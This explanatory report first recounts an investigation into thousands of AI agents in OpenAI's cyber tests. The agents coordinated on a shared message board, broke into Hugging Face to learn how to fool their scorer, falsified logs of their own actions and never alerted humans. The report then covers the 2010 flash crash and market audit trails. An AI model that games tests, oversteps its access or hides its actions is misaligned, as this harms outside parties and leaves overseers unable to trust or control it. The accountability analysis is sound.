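| Gained administrator control of that server | 26 June | 5 July (9 days) | By 5 August (40 days) |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) |
| Gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | 19 July | The same day | By 5 August (17 days) |

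On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd network activity, and responders correctly linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board. Even with the source identified, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, which is more troubling than the delays. The server failed on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had set up a new message board.

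According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although an internal team had seen such activity in May. This was again the problem of many hands, because the people who knew about the activity weren't the ones with the authority to act on it. Identifying the source early therefore led to very little control.

### From tens of thousands of agents to 700

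OpenAI then asked outsiders to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days working at OpenAI's offices and reported on that work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

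OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. The investigators first ran a text search for the message board's address and found roughly 1,200 agents that had used it, posting over 70,000 messages and files. They then used GPT-5.6 Sol to search those agents' transcripts, each a record of a single run, for attacks on Hugging Face or work that clearly served one, such as hunting for exposed credentials. This second search identified about 700 agents.

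The other 500 or so agents were bystanders only in a loose sense. An agent could still be among them if it had built a general tool for the board and the attackers later used that tool. An agent that briefly joined the attack and then went back to something else counts as a participant.

The names the agents chose for themselves also caused confusion. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of some project, and learned only on their third visit that certain agents called themselves that. Anyone on the board could also post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began signing their messages with the same kind of digital signature that an identifier scheme for agents would use. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and signed 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. No issuer vouched for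 these keys, so a signature proved only that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

Wijk and colleagues therefore relied on the transcripts to establish which agent had written each message. They took 100 messages at random and searched for the agent and step that had produced each one. They found the exact step for 93 messages. For six more, they found an agent that had probably or certainly written the message, and they could not explain the remaining one.

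The same check had gone very differently about ten days earlier, when OpenAI had given them only about 285 transcripts. They could trace three of 15 sampled messages about the Hugging Face attack to their authors (OpenAI later traced six). Most of the participants were missing from the data, which would not have been obvious from the transcripts alone. Sampling messages and looking for their authors is a simple way to check whether a set of traces is complete, and it would work just as well for a company with a dozen agents.

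### How the number of links grows

If each of $n$ agents can send a message to every other, the number of possible one-way links is

$$n(n-1).$$

Three agents, like the planner, searcher and verifier at the electrician's bank, have 6. With 1,200 agents there are 1,438,800. An error or an idea can also reach an agent through another one, and the number of routes with exactly one agent in between is

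$$n(n-1)(n-2).$$

That is still 6 for three agents, but for 1,200 it is 1,723,682,400.

These figures are upper limits, because most pairs of agents never exchanged anything and some were never running at the same time. But a shared board makes influence harder to trace in one respect. Anyone could read a post, and unlike a private message with a known recipient, it doesn't show who received it. The investigators had to find the readers by searching the transcripts.

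The transcripts also had no times for individual steps, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had checked the clock. In tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Some activity was lost when an agent's computing environment reset itself. The investigators think they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. On benchmarks with much smaller logs, the best judges find the faulty step in only about half of failures, so the general account here is much more reliable than any claim about a particular step.

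### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is good evidence that unsolvable tasks drove agents to the board, and it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own motives.

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The researchers had an AI agent label the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning as they joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited solutions or records of other runs. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent,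 and 21 mentioned helping the others. When the labeling agent had to choose one main motive for each, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

The two explanations overlap a lot, because an agent looking for records of old runs might want either the answers or clues about the scoring. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which fits both explanations. Moving the answers somewhere safer would help if the agents wanted the answers, but if they wanted to deceive the scorer, they would still tend to deceive after OpenAI had moved them.

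The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any solution they had reached by cheating. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting a result they already had. A correct explanation of the attack therefore includes this false belief, which nobody could have found from Hugging Face's event log.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these findings. Written reasoning doesn't always match what a model computes, as the tests with hints showed. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels on the 100 agents. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. They found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious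 change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one. The investigators didn't catch Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had also falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though a better forgery would have been harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but the two reports may cover different logs. A record that an agent can edit is much weaker evidence than one that a separate program keeps out of the agent's reach.

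### Which agent decided?

It is fairly easy to say which agent took particular steps. An agent called PHASEONE10841 opened the main message board on 8 July and asked the other agents for Hugging Face credentials the next day. Agent 38148c found some on 10 July and took the first files from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July. MARB051 then posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work. That afternoon, JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on the servers, and it helped coordinate what followed.

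None of the agents decided that the group would attack Hugging Face. They held no vote, and no leader gave a general order. PHASEONE[big], the most active organiser of the earlier work, handed out some tasks in the attack but wasn't one of its main coordinators. Over 90% of the agents already on the board joined in, mostly because they read about the breakthrough and thought it might be useful.

Under the counterfactual rule for failure attribution, attributing the attack to an agent depends on whether it would still have happened if that agent had acted properly. Nobody knows the answer for 38148c, but these agents often made the same discovery independently. Two of them invented personal mailboxes within hours of each other, and another message board existed about five hours before the main one. If ten agents were looking for credentials and each would eventually have found them, changing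 one agent's behavior would make no difference unless the other nine also changed. Each would then have a responsibility of $1/10$ on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, with the same weights, which probably explains why so many reacted alike. It may therefore seem natural to say that the model decided. The model is the right thing to identify if the aim is to retrain or withdraw it.

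Agents built on these two models didn't all behave the same way. One concluded that the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. 38148c vetoed the idea on the grounds that it amounted to manipulating a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. Each agent had its own task, history and selection of messages, and these could change what it did. To find out why most agents ignored their own ethical doubts while a few acted on them, an investigator has to compare individual agents.

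People's choices also mattered. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both had become more common as training went on. The training had also reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents. Staff let the run of 27 June continue and restarted the tests on 7 July. An analysis of only the agents' traces would leave out these choices. Many single steps can therefore be attributed to a particular agent, but it seems that the attack as a whole cannot.

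### What OpenAI could do once it knew

Responsibility was much simpler to assign at the company level. OpenAI had started the agents, chosen their models and written their instructions, so it was the operator whichever agent had acted. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, the day after the match.

OpenAI could also now stop them. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off most of the research environment's internet access. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of models derived from it. Even so, on 29 July it found and shut down one more saved version from the same family, which shows that a company can know which model it wants to withdraw without knowing everywhere it is running.

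Keeping a dangerous model out of use was surely the right priority, but it limited the investigation. Wijk and colleagues couldn't question the model or rerun any part of the attack with one thing changed, so they had to form their explanations by reading and couldn't test them by experiment.

OpenAI also plans to monitor its agents' written reasoning more widely. This might have worked in July, because agents frequently wrote that the attack was outside their task before going ahead. None of them alerted a human, and at most six considered it. OpenAI later ran some of the transcripts through its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The test was preliminary, and OpenAI ran it on an incident it already understood. This monitoring also depends on readable reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra's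 is harder to monitor.

Outsiders can check only part of this. OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text, and that OpenAI gave them much more data when they asked. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected to the terms and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR thinks a full inquiry should cover, including which training runs produced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. Both questions were outside the scope of the August investigation, so for now the only answers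 come from OpenAI.

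## The 2010 flash crash and the audit trail built after it

OpenAI owned every agent in the Hugging Face attack, so it could search all their transcripts and shut the agents down. Nobody has that power over a stock market, where thousands of firms run their own programs and keep their own records. On 6 May 2010, such programs helped push US share prices down by more than 5% in under five minutes, in what is now called the flash crash. Prices recovered almost as quickly.

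Most of the programs were simple trading algorithms, not neural networks. Their owners could read the rules and say why a program had sent a particular order. Unreadable networks therefore can't be the reason people still disagree about what caused the crash.

### Twenty-eight minutes

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in share prices. Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion in the early morning.

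The table is based on the September 2010 report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). High-frequency firms use programs that buy and sell very quickly and hold little at any moment.

| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
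| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%. High-frequency firms, which had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency firms trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price drops another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
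| About 2:51 | The fund group's program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Some individual shares moved much more sharply. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities were at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The main indices ended the day only about 3% down.

### How sensible rules fed one another

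The fund group's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Sticking to a small share of trading normally keeps a seller from swamping the market, but this program sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. When the same group had made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time, it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

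The flaw is that trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Suppose other people trade $B$ contracts a minute for unrelated reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands $k$ times within the minute, including the first sale. If the program sells $q_t$ contracts in one minute, then in the next it sells

$$q_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + k\,q_t).$$

With $B = 20{,}000$ and no resales ($k = 1$), the program settles at about 1,980 contracts a minute. If each contract changes hands eight times, it settles at about 6,430. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, the program keeps selling faster until it has nothing left to sell. These numbers are invented, but the real volume also rose steeply. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, the market traded 73,880 contracts in the five minutes from 2:30 and 247,653 in the five minutes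 from 2:40. Nine per cent of that volume is about 1,330 contracts a minute in the first period and 4,460 in the second. Resales caused only part of the increase, since many other investors were selling too.

The regulators' account contains a longer loop, which runs through programs with many different owners.

1. The fund group's program sells, and high-frequency firms buy many of the contracts.
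2. Those firms never hold more than a few thousand contracts, so they soon sell again, often to one another.
3. The resales raise the volume, and the fund group's program sells faster.
4. The price falls so quickly that investors who might have bought are unable or unwilling to step in.
5. Arbitrage traders, who profit from price differences between markets, buy the cheap E-minis and sell shares. This carries the fall into the stock market.
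6. Programs that normally offer to buy and sell shares pause automatically, because prices have moved beyond preset limits.
7. Orders to sell a share at any price now find no real buyers. They meet "stub quotes", offers as low as a penny that dealers post only because they have to quote some price at all times.

Each step made sense for the firm that took it. A high-frequency firm that kept its contracts would have been betting against a seller whose total order it couldn't see. Dealers whose programs had paused told the regulators they feared the prices came from faulty data, or that the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave them with only one side of a deal. But the firms' programs were reacting to one another's orders, so a test of any single program in a normal market would probably have found nothing wrong.

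Researchers have reproduced this kind of failure in a simulated market. *Rock around the Clock* (2014) defines a flash crash as a fall of at least 5% followed by a recovery within 30 minutes. Such crashes occurred only when the simulation included high-frequency traders. Because the modellers chose the traders' rules, the result is evidence that fast trading can produce a crash without an outside cause, but much weaker evidence about the crash on 6 May.

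### The dispute over the cause

The regulators began their account with the large sale but did not blame it for everything. Bart Chilton, one of the CFTC's commissioners, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The report did not name the seller, but a New York Times article quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The article adds that Barclays Capital supplied the algorithm and Waddell & Reed chose the settings, so two companies were involved in the 9% rule.

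CME Group (2010) objected the day after the report came out, noting that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The seller did more than half of its selling while the price was rising.

These figures don't contradict the regulators', who put the program's sales at 35,000 contracts by 2:45, with 40,000 still to come, because the two sides were dividing by different totals. CME Group compared the sale with all trading, which includes the same contracts passing back and forth. The regulators also looked at investors who were building up or reducing a position instead of trading in and out. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 more contracts than they bought, and the program's 35,000 were about 44% of that. The buyers in the group took only about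 50,000, which left a gap of 30,000, less than the program alone had sold.

The second comparison seems more relevant, because a contract that a firm buys and resells within seconds puts little lasting pressure on the price. CME Group also had an interest in defending its own market. But the subtraction assumes that everyone else would have traded the same way if the fund group had not traded, and nobody can check that.

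In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues asked whether high-frequency firms had behaved differently that day. They had a record of every E-mini trade completed during stock market hours from 3 to 6 May, with codes for the buyer's and seller's accounts. They classed 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, based on how those accounts had traded on the previous three days. They compared each second's change in these accounts' holdings with the change in price. The relationship was statistically the same during the crash as before it, though it changed for slower market makers. The 16 accounts' share of trading fell from an average of 34.2% on the earlier days to 28.6% on 6 May.

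This is good evidence that the high-frequency firms didn't suddenly change how they traded. They may still have contributed to the crash, because a habit of selling quickly that is harmless when there are plenty of buyers may be damaging when there are few. Kirilenko and colleagues made no claim about cause here, since holdings and prices affect each other. Their study is also less independent as support for the official account than it may seem, because the regulators had relied partly on an early version of the study.

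In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC (2015) announced a civil case against Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, for manipulating the E-mini market. BrokeAndBroker's *FULL TEXT Criminal Complaint in USA v. Sarao Flash Crash Case* (2015) lists the 22 counts in the criminal complaint. The authorities accused Sarao of "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept. Other traders see what looks like a crowd of sellers and lower their prices. The authorities alleged that this had contributed to the crash.

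Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, the conduct he admitted ran from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. His plea establishes that he broke the law, but it doesn't show whether the market would have crashed without him. His manipulation spanned more than five years, and nearly all of those days passed without a crash. His orders might still have been enough to cause one on a day when buyers were already scarce.

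CME Group (2015) responded that it had analysed all activity in its markets and concluded, "along with regulators", that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 report, whose account of the crash begins in the futures market.

### What each side's data could show

| Who | What they could see | What they could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| SEC and CFTC staff | Trading in futures and shares, and interviews with firms | What would have happened without the large sale |
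| CME Group | All activity on its own exchange | How each seller's orders changed what the others did |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every completed E-mini trade, by account | Anything about orders that traders cancelled |
| Prosecutors | Sarao's conduct, including cancelled orders | How others would have traded without him |

Better data could fill a gap in the third row. Spoofers cancel their deceptive orders before they execute, so the trades Kirilenko and colleagues studied could not have revealed spoofing.

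Detailed records did help with the narrower question of whether the fund group's program had sent orders that would trade immediately. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that it never had. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen studied the program's own trading and found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

More data of this kind probably wouldn't settle the main dispute. Bad news, large sales, spoofing and high-frequency trading all occurred on other days without a crash, so the crash may have needed several of them together. Dividing responsibility among them, as Chockler and Halpern's measure does for votes, requires knowing which combinations would still have caused the crash. Investigators can't find this out by rerunning 6 May without one of the traders, although a developer can restart a team of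 agents from a saved step.

### One record for every order

Regulators in 2010 also had no single record covering the whole stock market. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the separate sources as slow and prone to error, partly because they often had no common field for matching entries. The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The exchanges reported in July 2024, 14 years after the proposal, that the CAT was fully in place.

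Under the rule, a broker that receives an order reports codes for the customer and itself, the time, and the terms of the order, such as the share, price and quantity. Brokers and exchanges send further records whenever they pass on, change, cancel or complete the order. Investigators can use the records of cancelled orders to look for spoofing.

Each firm numbers its orders in its own way, so the system has to link the records. Suppose a broker receives an order for 500 shares and sends 300 to one exchange and 200 to another. The broker reports the number it attached to each transfer, and each exchange reports the number it received. The system matches these numbers and links all the records to the original order. These links, which the electrician's bank and its supplier lacked, let an investigator follow the order from the customer to the final trades.

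The Consolidated Audit Trail covers shares and options, not futures, so it would not include the E-mini sale or Sarao's orders. Anyone reconstructing a similar day would still have to match it with CME Group's records. The rule also requires firms to report who placed an order, but not which program or version chose it. Since 2018, European rules have required investment firms to report a code for the algorithm responsible for a trade.

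### The price of the record

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. One reason is that trading has generated far more than the 58 billion records a day the plan anticipated.

The exchanges pay for the system and often pass the cost on to brokers. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group challenged this arrangement in court. According to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025), a federal court struck down the funding plan in July 2025 but put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis.

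Privacy was the other main complaint, since the original plan would have put investors' names and social security numbers in the same database as their trades. The SEC has retreated from this in stages. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of Americans. A January 2026 order lets them delete older personal data and extends the change to foreigners and companies. The CAT can still show that one customer placed two orders, but regulators must get the customer's name from another source, such as an older system for requesting data from brokers. This is similar to the proposal that an AI agent should carry a code while the issuer keeps the operator's name. Keeping names out of the database makes a stolen copy less dangerous but investigations somewhat slower.

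The SEC (2026) approved further savings on 27 March, which the proposal estimated at $55 million to $73 million a year (Katten, *A Leaner CAT for 2026*). The changes include keeping data for less time and dropping some processing and reporting (XBRL International, *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail*, 2026). Shorter storage has a drawback, because investigators may need the data years later. The case against Sarao came almost five years after the crash.

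In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on the whole system, including whether to change how it is funded. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, replied in June. Its *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* repeats its request that the SEC pay for the CAT from its own budget. The SEC is considering funding and running the system directly, but Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reports that this is unlikely before late 2027.

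### Stopping a market without knowing who is selling

The exchange needed none of this to halt the fall in the E-mini. Its software pauses trading when a chain of automatic orders is about to push the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. The pause on 6 May lasted five seconds, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new starting price by auction. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, probably before anyone outside the fund group's circle knew who the large seller was.

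The timing suggests that the pause worked, although we can't rule out from a single case that the price was about to turn anyway. Who pauses also matters, because the exchange's pause in the E-mini market stopped buyers and sellers together. In the stock market, individual dealers' programs stopped themselves, so buyers left while sell orders kept arriving, which helped produce the penny trades.

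The SEC soon introduced automatic trading pauses, called circuit breakers, for every share in the S&P 500. CME Group wanted similar pauses across all these markets and an end to stub quotes. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee made its recommendations even though, as it noted, "different observers place different weights on the impact of each factor". Under current rules, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, except near the end of the day. That rule would have applied on 6 May, when the main indices, already down over 4%, fell a further 5% to 6%.

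The exchanges also corrected the worst results without deciding who was at fault. That evening they agreed to cancel every trade 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. Investors who had sold at a penny got their shares back, but someone who had sold at 55% below the earlier price did not. Because the exchanges chose the 60% threshold only after the market had closed, CME Group asked for standards known in advance.

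Neither remedy stops a repeat offender. Sarao admitted that he kept manipulating the market for almost four years after the crash. A circuit breaker can limit the damage from a spoofer's orders, but someone has to identify the spoofer to stop the orders.

### Trading programs that learn

The central banks have since become concerned about programs that learn their own rules. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also thought models could manipulate a market without their managers intending or knowing it. A spoofing case against a firm using such a model would be harder than the one against Sarao, because spoofing requires intending to cancel the order.

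The SEC's 2026 review concentrates on older problems. It has headings on cost, governance, the linking of orders, privacy and cybersecurity, but none on AI or on identifying the program behind an order. If a neural network had placed the fund group's order, the CAT could lead investigators to the customer's account, but it would not show which version of the network had been running or why it sold. In 2010, investigators could at least obtain the 9% rule and work out how it would react to rising volume.

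Kirilenko and colleagues' method would still be usable, because it compares how accounts traded before and during a crash and doesn't require anyone to understand the programs. But it assumes that an account stands for the same trader throughout. If a firm replaced its model on the night of 5 May, the researchers might attribute any resulting change in behaviour to the crash.
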